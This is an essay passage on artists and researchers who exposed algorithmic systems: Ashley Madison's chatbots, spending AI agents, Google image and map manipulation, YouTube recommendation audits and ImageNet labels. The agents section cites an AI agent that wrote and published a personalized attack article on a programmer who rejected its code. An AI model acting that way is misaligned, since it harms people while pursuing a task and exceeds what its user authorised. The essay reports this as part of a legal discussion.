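Van der Goot, unlike Bitnik, had not sent the program anywhere dangerous. He could have read every tweet it used and found no threat, because the threat came from how the program happened to combine pieces of them. Nobody intended it, and the bot that received it could not be frightened. But a person reading the message could not have known this, and the police could hardly ignore a threat that named an event.

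The incident is poor evidence about anything more specific. The reports rest on van der Goot's account, and Digital Journal allowed that it might be a hoax. With the bot gone, other people could not rerun it to see how often it produced something alarming. Techdirt's *Twitter Bot 'Issues' Death Threat, Police Investigate* discussed the case alongside the darknet shopper and noted that it was still unsettled who, if anyone, was liable for a bot's actions. In practice, the police visited the owner, who then switched the bot off.

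### The invented women of Ashley Madison

After the shopper, Bitnik turned to bots that a company had built to make money on Ashley Madison, its Canadian dating site for married people who wanted affairs. In July and August 2015, a group calling itself the Impact Team stole and published the site's internal data, including its code, customer records and the chief executive's emails. Bitnik used this material in a series of installations.

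EPFL's *Ashley Madison Angels At Work Near Lausanne* describes a 2017 version with 50 screens on trolley stands. Each screen represented one of the invented women who had been closest to the exhibition, and who approached men with pick-up lines from a list, such as "Care for a chat?" In San Francisco the same year, the artists showed 51 invented women, with masked faces, in a room of pink light and carpet. The women had names, ages and real street addresses. The London list in Annka Kultys Gallery's *!Mediengruppe Bitnik* places "E-Claires", born in 1982, at Hackney Community College.

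Weisskopf explained to Salvaggio, in *!Mediengruppe Bitnik*, how the system worked. A script known as the "motherbot" produced the fake women, which the company called "angels". One would appear near a man when he logged in, and another might message him when he logged out to bring him back. Men paid for each exchange, and the artists found that $100 did not buy much conversation. Weisskopf thought the bots were crude but their timing was clever. It worked because people who are flirting will forgive an odd reply or a sudden change of subject.

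The leak is strong evidence for this account of how the bots worked because it included the code, so anyone with a copy could check which message followed which action. Journalists had already studied the files, and Bitnik's contribution was to let visitors stand among the bots and hear their lines.

Counting the bots and the real women is harder. EPFL's description gives 75,000 female chatbots, 32 million male users and "virtually no human women". The last claim resembles the finding of an early analysis, Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, that at most about 12,000 profiles seemed to belong to active women. Gizmodo later added a note that its figures for female users rested partly on a misreading of the data. After further study of the code, Gizmodo reported more than 70,000 female bots, a figure that the legal blog Internet and Technology Law quotes. For San Francisco, Weisskopf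 spoke of 270 bots, but The Glass Room's *Ashley Madison Angels at Work in San Francisco* gives 211, for 68,935 registered users.

The FTC, the American consumer regulator, gives a slightly different account, in which company staff created "engager profiles" and communicated through them as if they were real women. Its complaint counts 24,414 of these, according to JD Supra's *One Less (Regulator) Affair for AshleyMadison.com*. The FTC also says that about 16 million of the 19 million US profiles were of men. That leaves about 3 million others, far more than the fakes counted in the complaint, although not all of them necessarily belonged to women who used the site. The safest reading is that the company used large numbers of invented women to get men to pay, and that software sent some of the messages and, if the FTC is right, staff sent others. The leak doesn't support the claim that there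 were almost no real women.

Using stolen data can also hurt people who did nothing to deserve exposure. Ashley Madison's customers had trusted the site with a secret, and an artwork that sends visitors to the leak could expose them again. Bitnik mostly avoided this by displaying the bots and giving only totals for the customers. "We never want to expose people, we only want to expose systems," Smoljo says in the Exposing the Invisible interview. This is a better rule than the one Cirio and Ludovico followed with Lovely Faces, their dating site of Facebook users.

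But it is difficult to separate the fake profiles from real members in this data. The FTC says the company built its fake profiles with information from existing members, so an invented woman could carry details that belonged to a real one. Bitnik's masks would hide a borrowed photograph but not a borrowed username or year of birth. An artist working with such a leak could reduce the risk of exposing real members by inventing new names and ages, which would do little to weaken the point about the company.

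In this case the company did answer for its bots. In December 2016, by then renamed Ruby, it agreed to pay $1.6 million to the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia in a settlement that also covered its poor security. Fortune (2016) reported that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The regulators did not need a theory of robot responsibility, because the company had designed the profiles to deceive its customers and profited from them.

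### Agents with a budget

In 2014 a bot with its own money was unusual enough to exhibit. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

These agents interpret what their users want, whereas Bitnik's program chose at random. This makes them more useful and their mistakes harder to predict. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, a commentary by Wagman (2026), is subtitled "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Bitnik's budget illustrates the problem, since it limited how much the bot could spend but still allowed it to buy $48 worth of ecstasy.

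The law has not settled who pays when an AI agent makes a bad purchase. Under existing US law the agent cannot be responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). That leaves the people and companies around it, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the choice among them "wide open". Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the protections for buyers murky.

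*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) imagines an agent that decides by itself to commit a crime, and argues that nobody may be guilty. The agent is not a legal person, the developer did not foresee the act, and the user did not intend it, so the victim has no one to hold to account. The paper cites an agent that wrote and published a "personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. This attack followed from the task the agent was pursuing, so it is harder to dismiss as an accident than the threat Van der Goot's bot produced by shuffling words.

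*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), by contrast, argues that a bot cannot consent to anything and is therefore a tool, like a hammer, whose user is responsible for what it does. Even if the law recognised bots as agents, it adds, their acts would still bind the person who deployed them. Bitnik said essentially the same about their own bot.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Crimes often require intent or knowledge, which a user may lack, but a person can be bound by a contract or owe a bill for a result they never wanted. The hammer comparison works for the darknet shopper because its makers chose the market and ran the code. It works less well for a subscriber who asks an agent to find a cheap jacket and receives a counterfeit, because the company that built the agent had much more influence than the subscriber over how it chose.

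Online shops already have some ways to deal with bad purchases. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points to the buyer guarantees of marketplaces such as Amazon, and suggests that the technical rules of online commerce could make software follow a human agent's duties of loyalty and disclosure more faithfully than people do. It also raises a concern about scale, such as what would happen if many users told their agents to buy as much hand sanitiser as possible. Google's payment protocol for agents records what each party to a purchase was shown, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says the protocol does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

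Those records could still be useful to an auditor. An artist could give a consumer agent $100 and the same vague instruction every week, keep the full log, and publish everything it bought, including the dull purchases. Repeating the instruction with a different stated age, income or neighbourhood would allow a comparison like those in the résumé studies. Bitnik's bot exercised no judgement, so its purchases could reveal something only about the market, but the purchases of an agent that makes choices would also be evidence about its judgement.

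## What was revealed about search, maps and recommended videos?

Unlike Bitnik's random shopper, search engines, maps and video sites choose what people see by rules that their owners mostly keep secret. Outsiders can study those rules by changing a system's inputs and recording its outputs. A Swedish design student did this with six photographs of hands, and a Berlin artist with a handcart full of phones. Over about five years, work on YouTube by a writer, a designer and a campaigning organisation progressed from one person's alarming searches to a randomised experiment.

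### A search for "hand"

In 2015 Johanna Burai searched Google Images for a picture of a hand for a college assignment. All 800 hands in the results were white, according to *World White Web* (Meinking, 2015), an interview for the magazine Dazed. Burai first assumed that Google had tailored the results to Sweden, so she asked a friend in South Africa to run the same search. The friend got the same results (Velkova and Kaun, 2019, *Algorithmic resistance*). A search for "black hand" produced mostly drawings, and "African hand" produced white hands reaching towards Black ones. The BBC's *How a designer took on Google over the 'world white web'* adds that searches for "foot" and "nose" also returned white skin.

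The South African search was a small but sensible control. One friend cannot represent all of Google's users, but the matching results made Burai's location an unlikely explanation. They suggested that Google Images treated white skin as the default, so people had to ask for any other skin color.

Responding to another accusation of racism, a Google spokesperson said that image results reflect how often types of image appear on the web and how people describe them, according to B&T's *Google Accused Of "Racist" Search Image Results*. If websites label a white hand "hand" and a Black hand "black hand", a search engine could produce Burai's results even if its algorithm did not favour white hands. Burai partly agreed, telling the BBC that she did not think Google was racist and that people should change how they name the pictures they upload.

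A Brazilian campaign two years later partly supports this explanation. In March 2017 the organisation Desabafo Social searched several commercial image banks for ordinary words such as "family". It found that people had to add the word "black" to see Black people, although 54 percent of Brazilians are Black, according to The Drum's *Racial inequality campaign challenges Getty Images and Shutterstock's search algorithm* (2017). Google does not run Shutterstock or Depositphotos, so its ranking cannot be the whole cause. But each image bank has search software too, and the searches could not show whether the problem came from that software or from the pictures and their labels.

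If Google's ranking had merely pushed non-white hands down the list, some should have appeared among the 800 results in Burai's search. Their complete absence, if the count is right, suggests that the cause was how pictures were labelled or which pictures were available. To settle the matter, an auditor would have to compare the share of non-white hands among all pictures labelled "hand" with their share of the top results, and only Google could do that properly.

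Burai's observation is still correct, since a person who searched for a hand in 2015 saw white hands, whatever the reason. But the right fix depends on the reason, and Burai chose a remedy that did not require Google's cooperation.

### How six photographs reached the top

Burai photographed the hands of six non-white friends and set out to get the pictures into Google's top results. She knew little about how Google worked, so she consulted people who raise websites' rankings for a living. They told her that it was nearly impossible, and that her best chance was to have many highly ranked websites publish the pictures without changing the file names. PageRank, Google's best-known ranking method, scores a page largely by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. A large international news site would therefore help much more than a local paper.

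In May 2015 she launched a website called World White Web, where people could download the photographs, and sent the media a press release about Google's results. Dazed, Fader and BuzzFeed covered the project, and Dazed published all six photographs. Al Jazeera made a half-hour programme about racial bias in technology, and Swedish public broadcasters interviewed her. Within months, several of her photographs were among the top results for "hand". Velkova and Kaun found in 2019 that some of the six were still usually in the top ten, although their positions changed.

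This is better evidence than the original search, because Burai changed something and then saw a specific result. The campaign almost certainly raised these six pictures in the results. Google told the BBC that it updates its systems constantly, but an unrelated update that made the results more diverse would also have raised other people's pictures of non-white hands. It is less clear which part of the campaign worked, because Burai used the file names, the links and the news coverage at once, and Google says its algorithms use more than 200 signals.

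Velkova and Kaun call the project "repair", a word they borrow from the scholar Steve Jackson. In their account, repair is an improvised and partial correction that a user makes after a system has produced its output. The user leaves the code as it is and uses the system's own logic to get a result its makers did not plan. Velkova and Kaun describe this as "complicit" resistance, because Burai accepted Google's power to rank pictures and used it for her own purpose. This also makes her a good example of de Certeau's tactics.

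The repair changed the results for one word, but not for "foot", "nose" or any other search. It also depended on journalists, who are unlikely to write a new story for each body part. Velkova and Kaun acknowledge that a campaign could use the same method to strengthen an existing bias or spread extremism. Activists had already kept an unflattering meaning of an American politician's name in Google's results for more than a decade. In a gentler case, the artist Gretchen Andrew pushed her own paintings to the top of the image results for "ovarian cancer" to offer an alternative to clinical pictures.

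Burai's success also made "hand" a poor test word. Someone who repeated the search in 2019 would have seen more varied hands and might have concluded that Google had dealt with the problem, when some of those images were there because of the campaign. An auditor today would do better to search for dozens of ordinary words that nobody has campaigned about. Image results are still easy to count, but Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its text results, and a reader cannot tell how much each source contributed to a summary.

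### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

For *Google Maps Hacks*, Simon Weckert pulled a small red cart containing 99 smartphones, all running Google Maps, along almost empty streets in Berlin in the summer of 2019. In his video, published in February 2020 for the fifteenth anniversary of Google Maps, the streets on the screen turn from green to red, the colour for heavy traffic. Weckert (2020) describes the result as a virtual traffic jam that could send drivers down other roads.

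The trick works because Google estimates traffic from phones. According to NDTV, the phones on a road report their speed, and the map shows a jam when many of them are moving slowly. Weckert told Vice that he walked back and forth for an hour or two in each place. He used rented Android phones, each with its own SIM card, according to Vice's *How to Fake a Traffic Jam on Google Maps*.

Each phone accurately reported its location and slow speed. The error apparently came afterwards, when Google Maps treated the 99 phones as a line of slow vehicles.

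Weckert may have faked the video, a possibility NDTV raised because he had released few details. The Irish Times' *Berlin artist 'hacks' Google Maps to cause fake traffic alert* reports that a Google spokesperson declined to say whether the event had taken place, but said that the company enjoyed creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". The spokesperson added that the map also draws on sources other than phone locations. Oddity Central's *Man Creates Virtual Traffic Jam on Google Maps* quotes a commenter who claimed to be an engineer on Google Maps and believed that the stunt was possible, but this is weak support because the commenter is unnamed.

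Earlier research provides much stronger support. *How Hackers Could Trigger Traffic Jams with Smartphones* reports that Tobias Jeske, a doctoral student in Hamburg, had shown how someone who controlled an Android phone could send false traffic data to Google. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied Waze, a navigation app that also relies on its users' phones. They created "Sybil devices", phones that exist only in software. A single one could report false jams and accidents and automatically reroute Waze's users.

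Specialists already knew that outsiders could fool traffic maps, which makes Weckert's stunt believable even without Google's confirmation. His version required no programming, and anyone could understand it from a short video. It also exposed a slightly different weakness. Wang and colleagues blamed the lack of strong checks on whether a device is really where it reports being. Such a check would guard against invented phones, but it would not have stopped Weckert, whose phones really were where they reported being.

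Weckert had little evidence that drivers changed their routes. Business Insider's *An artist wheeled 99 smartphones around in a wagon* says that the red streets caused drivers to take other routes, but Weckert told Vice only of a "subjective feeling" that the traffic had changed. To measure this, he would have had to count cars on the street and on the likely detours, with the phones on and then off. Repeating the walk with fewer phones would have been just as useful, because a prankster needs some money and patience to use 99, whereas if 10 are enough, an ordinary bus stuck at a stop might produce a false jam by accident.

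Weckert did not know in 2020 whether Google had already changed Maps to prevent such stunts. His video is therefore good evidence of how Maps worked in the summer of 2019, but not of how it works today. The experiment is cheap enough to repeat, though a tester should use a private or very quiet road, because a false jam might delay strangers who don't know they are taking part.

### One viewer's searches

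James Bridle's essay about children's videos came much closer to an audit than the salt circle, which tested no real car. In The Guardian's *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children* (2018), Bridle recalls reading a New York Times report on the subject in November 2017. For *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), Bridle then searched YouTube for "finger family", the name of a nursery rhyme, in a browser window that kept no record of earlier searches. Among the top results was a video in which the heads of Disney characters floated onto the wrong bodies while a cartoon girl cried. Its title was a string of popular search terms, including "Wrong Heads", "Learn Colors" and "Nursery Rhymes". The channel that made it had 170 subscribers.

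In the official Peppa Pig cartoon, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa. When Bridle searched for "peppa pig dentist", the first page of results included an imitation in which Peppa is more or less tortured before she turns into a series of Iron Man robots.

Bridle inferred that YouTube's way of ranking and paying for videos encouraged people to make this material. Producers earned money from views, which they got by combining words and characters that were already popular. Even professional performers ended up acting out lists of keywords. In the essay, which The Daily Dot republished, Bridle called the system "complicit in the abuse".

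Bridle acknowledged other explanations. Some of the videos were plainly parodies by adults who wanted to shock other adults. A friend in the business thought a studio of perhaps half a dozen people could make the rest cheaply for advertising money. View counts were unreliable because bots played many of the videos and posted comments on them. Bridle could not say who had made the videos, how much of the work was automatic, or how many children had seen them.

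The essay is strong evidence that YouTube could return such a video to a child's innocent search. It gives the search terms and the titles, and Bridle used a private window, so Bridle's own viewing history is unlikely to have caused the results. The essay cannot establish how often such results appeared. YouTube maintained that they were very rare and that it removed them quickly. Bridle thought the growing number of complaints from parents refuted this, but something very rare can still happen to thousands of families on a site as large as YouTube. Both searches tested YouTube's search engine, so they revealed much less about its recommender system.

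### Six invented viewers

In July 2020 the designer Tomo Kihara released TheirTube, a website that displays the YouTube home pages of six imaginary people: a fruitarian, a prepper getting ready for disaster, a liberal, a conservative, a conspiracist and a climate denier. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, paid for it.

Kihara interviewed people who felt that YouTube had put them in a bubble of similar videos, then created an account to imitate each type of user. The accounts subscribed to the channels the interviewees had followed and watched those channels' videos. TheirTube then collected the recommendations on each account's home page every day, according to FlowingData's *What YouTube recommendations look like for others* (2020). Kihara says in *TheirTube* that the code is open so that other people can build their own versions.

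These accounts are effectively sock puppets, though they aren't called that. Unlike Bridle's searches, they tested the recommender directly, produced a dated record rather than a few examples, and let visitors compare the recommendations different viewers received on the same day.

Kihara concluded that recommendations can drastically shape a person's experience of YouTube and, as a result, their view of the world. The accounts' home pages did differ, but each account had already subscribed to the channels of its type. YouTube could have recommended climate denial videos to the climate denier accounts simply because they subscribed to such channels, so TheirTube could not show that YouTube had led anybody into a bubble. A better test would use new accounts with mild interests, let them follow whatever YouTube suggested, and record where they ended up after a month. Using several accounts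 for each type would also help, since chance may affect what appears on any one account's home page.

Kihara later began work on TheirTok, a version for TikTok. According to Mozilla, participants at a workshop in Amsterdam were to train a new account while playing a fictional person, such as someone melancholic. Starting from an empty account would come closer to testing how a recommender responds to a new user.

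### What real viewers regretted

Mozilla had also been collecting stories, and in 2019 it published 28 of them as YouTube Regrets. One came from the parent of a 10-year-old girl who had looked for dance videos, found ones promoting extreme diets, and begun to restrict what she ate. Such stories describe real people, which TheirTube's accounts could not do, but they don't show how common these experiences are.

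To calculate how often people regretted the videos they watched, Mozilla needed to know how many they watched without regret. It built RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report a bad video and, if they wished, send the trail of up to five pages that had led them to it. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers 37,380 volunteers who installed the extension between July 2020 and May 2021. Only 1,662 of them filed reports, 3,362 in total, but the rate also depended on the number of videos the other volunteers watched.

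The best-known result is that 71 percent of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. This figure proves very little by itself, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations also accounted for at least 70 percent of viewing time. The reporting rates are more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had found by searching. Mozilla describes this as a difference of 40 percent, although the published rates give nearly 45 percent.

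Mozilla inferred that "the algorithm is the problem". But people who search for a video usually know what they want, and they may be less inclined to complain when they get it. They might have regretted the same video if YouTube had recommended it. The volunteers had also installed a tool for investigating recommendations, which could have made them quicker to report recommended videos. Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may not resemble other users, that they applied their own ideas of regret, and that the study can describe what happened but not explain why.

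Many of the regretted videos broke no rules. A team of 41 research assistants employed by the University of Exeter watched about a third of the reported videos and judged them against YouTube's guidelines. From this sample, Mozilla estimated that 12.2 percent should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended by it. Mozilla also compared the rate at which volunteers reported regrets with YouTube's published figure that about 17 of every 10,000 views go to videos that violate its policies. Because the volunteers' rate was no higher, Mozilla thought its idea of regret was reasonable. The comparison is poor. If only about an eighth of the regrets involved rule-breaking, the volunteers were reporting fewer than two such videos in every 10,000, which suggests that they overlooked or ignored most of them.

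Where volunteers had sent a record of the videos they had watched beforehand, the assistants judged 43.3 percent of the regretted recommendations to be completely unrelated to those videos. One volunteer went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video attacking the moderator of a presidential debate. Both findings would have been hard to reach with invented accounts. A recommender that only reinforced people's interests, the pattern TheirTube shows, would not have suggested the debate video.

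The rate of regrets was also 60 percent higher in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 videos against 11.0. An artist working with six accounts in English would never have noticed this gap. Mozilla suspected that YouTube enforced its rules less well in other languages, but acknowledged that people in different countries may also differ in how they use the internet and what they report.

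### Testing the "dislike" button

In 2022 Mozilla moved from observing YouTube's recommendations to experimenting with them. YouTube gives viewers several ways to refuse a recommendation, and *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether these had any effect.

The new version of RegretsReporter added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos on YouTube. Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed* explains that the button looked the same to everyone but did different things. Depending on the volunteer's group, a click told YouTube that the person disliked the video, was not interested in it, did not want that channel, or wanted the video removed from their watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing. The extension recorded what YouTube recommended next. The 22,722 participants received about 568 million recommendations.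 The researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* says they also used a machine-learning model in the analysis.

This design tests a recommender the way the résumé studies tested employers, but it varies the button's message instead of the applicant's name. Because Mozilla assigned the groups at random, it could make a causal claim that the 2021 study could not support. The control group also accounts for the fact that unwanted videos sometimes go away on their own, which most personal experiments with YouTube can't do.

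Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that the "dislike" button prevented 12 percent of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11 percent. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, and "don't recommend channel", the most effective control, prevented 43 percent, according to *YouTube's dislike button doesn't do much, says new study* (2022). Slashdot's *Mozilla* reports that in an accompanying survey of about 2,750 people, 39.3 percent felt that the controls made no difference. One participant asked YouTube to stop showing war footage from Ukraine and soon received even grislier footage from the region.

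*The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the study, saying its method ignored how the controls actually work. The objection has some merit, because a person who dislikes one video about football may still want to see others, and YouTube would be wrong to hide the whole sport. The "don't recommend channel" button is labelled as blocking only one channel, so it has still worked if a different channel then supplies much the same video, though the viewer will be annoyed.

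The objection is more about how to interpret the percentages than whether they are accurate. They show that a viewer who wants less of something will usually keep getting it after clicking the buttons, though they don't prove that the buttons are broken. The survey suggests that many viewers had noticed. Mozilla had already proposed a simple remedy in 2021, labeling each control with its outcome, such as "Block future recommendations from this channel".

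All these figures describe YouTube in 2022 or earlier, and the company says it constantly updates its recommendations. A later study by the research organisation ISD again used test accounts, this time to examine what YouTube offers young American men. *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* reports that only 3 to 8 percent of the recommendations were news or politics, and that these came from across the ideological spectrum. ISD says this fits other work challenging the claim that YouTube's algorithm has a political bias. The finding is a useful corrective to TheirTube, where most of the six characters had a political cause and were recommended videos about it. It doesn't contradict Mozilla's experiment, since a viewer can have a varied home page and still be unable to remove unwanted videos from it.

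## What was revealed about how machines label and recognise people?

In September 2019 people began posting the labels that ImageNet Roulette, a website by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, had given their faces. The dates don't support press reports that the work forced the removal of 600,000 pictures from ImageNet, one of the best-known collections of training data. There is much better evidence for the effects of Joy Buolamwini's work, which began with a trick mirror and became a formal audit of three companies.

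### A model trained only on people

ImageNet contains about 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains how researchers built it in 2009. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had started in 1985. Software typed each category into image search engines and downloaded the results. At the time, these engines found pictures mostly by their captions. More than 50,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked whether the pictures matched the categories.

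ImageNet's use of WordNet nouns as labels works well enough for objects such as dogsleds but badly for people, because WordNet includes insults and many of its nouns for people describe things a camera can't record. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, who can't be told apart by appearance.

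To show what such data would teach a machine, Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the "person" categories alone. They first removed proper nouns and any category with fewer than 100 pictures, according to the app's page, *ImageNet Roulette* (2019). *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019), an article in Wired, reports that the model had 2,395 categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the app looked for faces, passed them to the model, and returned the picture with a box and a label on each face. If the app found no face, the model labelled the whole scene.

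Many of the labels were merely odd. The app labelled John F. Kennedy a "politician", Joe Biden a "grinner" and Andrew Yang, another presidential candidate, a "Buddhist", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*. But when Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American man, uploaded a picture of himself and a friend, he got the labels "wrongdoer, offender". Users noticed that the app mostly labelled white people by occupation or another functional description, but often labelled people with darker skin only by race. One man uploaded several photographs of himself in different clothes and settings, and the app labelled him "black" every time.

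### What a label could prove

The model had to assign one of its categories to every face, even when none fitted well, so a strange label for one photograph proves little about that photograph. But the label must have been in the model's training data, which anyone could check against ImageNet's list of categories. The result also proves that a model trained on this data would apply that label to a stranger.

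In their full paper, Yang and colleagues showed that a model can learn categories that seem impossible to recognise by sight. They trained a classifier on 143 inoffensive "person" categories. Even for the categories that people had found hard to picture, it labelled 53 percent of test images correctly, compared with less than 1 percent expected from guessing. One reason is that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. ImageNet's "Bahamians" mostly wear traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model trained on these pictures can learn to recognise the costume, but it will label the wearer by nationality.

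The racial pattern in the app's labels is plausible but unmeasured. People are more likely to post a shocking label than a dull one, and the press reports include no count. Buolamwini had already assembled a set of portraits balanced by sex and skin type for her audit. Running those portraits through the app and counting the labels would easily have shown whether the pattern was real.

Nobody used the app to make decisions, either. ImageNet's creators told Wired that researchers rarely used the pictures in the "person" categories. Most used a smaller set of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those were kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. The academic audits that Yang and colleagues cite also covered only this smaller set, so the artists were examining a part of ImageNet that outside researchers had largely ignored.

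Alexander Wong, a professor at the University of Waterloo, told Wired that about 15 percent of the "nonperson" pictures in that smaller set contain people. A model can learn from these to associate Black people with basketball, for example. Barber thought such biases were more likely to have reached widely used models than anything in the "person" labels.

### Did the artwork remove 600,000 images?

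*Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project* (Ruiz, 2019), a report for The Art Newspaper, links ImageNet's announcement to Crawford and Paglen's artwork ImageNet Roulette in its headline. Smithsonian magazine called the announcement a "reversal". Ruiz acknowledges that ImageNet's statement does not mention the artwork, but points out that it appeared five days after the artists' exhibition *Training Humans* opened in Milan. The artists said ImageNet Roulette had "achieved its aims" and took it offline.

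Yang and colleagues, who include members of the original ImageNet team, gave their own dates in a notice on the ImageNet website. ImageNet (2021) reported the removal in a later notice.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team begins a funded project on fairness | Yang and colleagues |
| January 2019 | The team stops downloads of the full dataset | Yang and colleagues |
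| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review | Yang and colleagues |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan | Crawford and Paglen |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces that it will remove 1,593 categories and 600,040 images | Yang and colleagues |
| 27 September 2019 | The artists take the app offline | *ImageNet Roulette* |
| January 2020 | The conference that accepted the team's paper meets in Barcelona | Yang and colleagues |
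| 11 March 2021 | ImageNet reports that it has removed the categories | ImageNet |

The exhibition opened in September 2019, a year after the ImageNet review began, so it cannot have caused the review. The artists might have influenced the team before then. They had been studying training data for two years, and their essay thanks Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020), a critique of the artists, also cites a public talk they gave in Berlin on 12 January 2019, the month the downloads stopped. But the review was already four months old by then, and Yang and colleagues state that they alone "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" it.

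The artwork may well have affected the timing of the announcement. The team published its summary while the paper was still under review, just as the app was becoming famous. The team doesn't say why, but if the app was the reason, the news came out about four months earlier than it otherwise would have. The app did not speed up the removal of the categories. The team hoped to release its first updates by the end of 2019, and ImageNet reported the removal more than a year after that.

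The announcement also explained why pictures were missing from ImageNet. Since January, people looking for them had found only a message about maintenance. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student who had studied ImageNet's biases, asked the team for the data and heard nothing, so he assumed the old website had technical trouble. Paglen was surprised that so much of a historically important database had vanished "without anybody saying anything". If the artwork did hasten the announcement, it helped researchers by getting them an explanation sooner, though this is a smaller achievement than the deletion of 600,000 images.

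### What was left in ImageNet

The ImageNet team's review was far more systematic than the app. Twelve graduate students went through the labels of all 2,832 "person" categories and flagged 1,593 of them, or 56 percent, as offensive or potentially offensive if misapplied. Mechanical Turk workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. The team admitted that this measure was imperfect. For example, "daughter" scored 5, although a photograph can't show that relationship.

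*The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined the cleaned version, which kept only those 158. Crawford also co-wrote the artists' essay, so the paper is not an independent verdict on their criticisms. But many of its findings are counts that anyone with the dataset could repeat. For example, 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories were still in ImageNet under other labels. All the people under "rapper" were Black men, and "sleeper" included people photographed without their knowledge while asleep on trains.

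Yang and colleagues defined what made a label unsafe, and the 12 students judged only the labels. Luccioni and Crawford are therefore partly mistaken in one criticism, that the team never defined "safe" and that the students judged images. The correction supports their main complaint, because the students passed "birth" as an inoffensive word and the graphic photographs of women giving birth stayed in the dataset.

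Luccioni and Crawford also checked which version of ImageNet developers were using. Of 65 models from a large public library, one had been trained on the cleaned version. Only 20 of the 65 were trained after that version was released, so one out of 20 is the fairer figure. At least 62 of the 65 used versions that still had the original "person" categories.

This makes the team's 2019 reassurance less convincing. Developers often use ImageNet for a first round of training and then retrain the model for another task, so these models will not necessarily label anyone a loser. But the insults and their pictures were part of that first round. Luccioni and Crawford could not find out how many commercial systems had used the data.

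### Face collections that disappeared

Adam Harvey, who made the anti-detection make-up of *CV Dazzle*, investigated face datasets with Jules LaPlace in the MegaPixels project. According to Crawford and Paglen's essay, Duke University responded to the research by taking down a large collection of surveillance-camera footage of its students. The collection's makers had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming people in public space and publishing the footage. Stanford took down a collection of faces recorded by a webcam in Brainwash, a San Francisco café, and the University of Colorado Colorado Springs also withdrew surveillance footage.

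In June 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb, then the largest public face-recognition dataset, with about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Despite its name, it included journalists, academics and activists, some known for criticising surveillance. The withdrawal followed a Financial Times investigation that drew on Harvey and LaPlace's work. Microsoft said only that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over".

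The order of events supports the claim of influence much better here than it does for ImageNet Roulette. The research came first, then the publicity, then the withdrawals, and the essay does not mention any reviews already under way. Microsoft's explanation could be true, but it does not account for the timing. The Duke case is the strongest because the problem was a specific breach of an ethics approval, which the university could check in its own records.

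Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the copies people already have. Crawford and Paglen warn that people had downloaded these collections countless times and had already used them in papers and products. For example, Luccioni and Crawford found 24 models trained on the 2011 version of ImageNet, which the official website no longer offers but file-sharing sites do. Crawford and Paglen also regret the loss of evidence, since an outsider who cannot see the data will find it harder to trace a fault in a working system to its source. An auditor who gets a dataset withdrawn would therefore do well to keep a record of its contents in a form that doesn't expose the people in it.

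### The women on the gallery wall

Crawford and Paglen criticised researchers for using people's faces without consent, but did much the same in their Milan exhibition, *Training Humans*. It included more than a hundred pictures from JAFFE, a set of facial expressions that the researcher Michael Lyons had made in 1996 with two colleagues from Kyushu University's psychology department. Ten Japanese women had volunteered to photograph themselves posing six expressions, such as anger and surprise, and a neutral face. They agreed to non-commercial scientific use of the pictures. In January 2020 the pictures also appeared in *Making Faces*, an exhibition at the Paris restaurant Maxim's during an event by the fashion company Prada.

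Lyons objected that nobody had asked the women for consent. The Fondazione Prada replied that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research, which is hard to accept for a show that sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their picture removed, and described this as a "freedom". Lyons answered that consent has to come first. IBM had made a similar offer to people in its face dataset, which Crawford and Paglen criticise in their essay for using photographs of "unsuspecting people".

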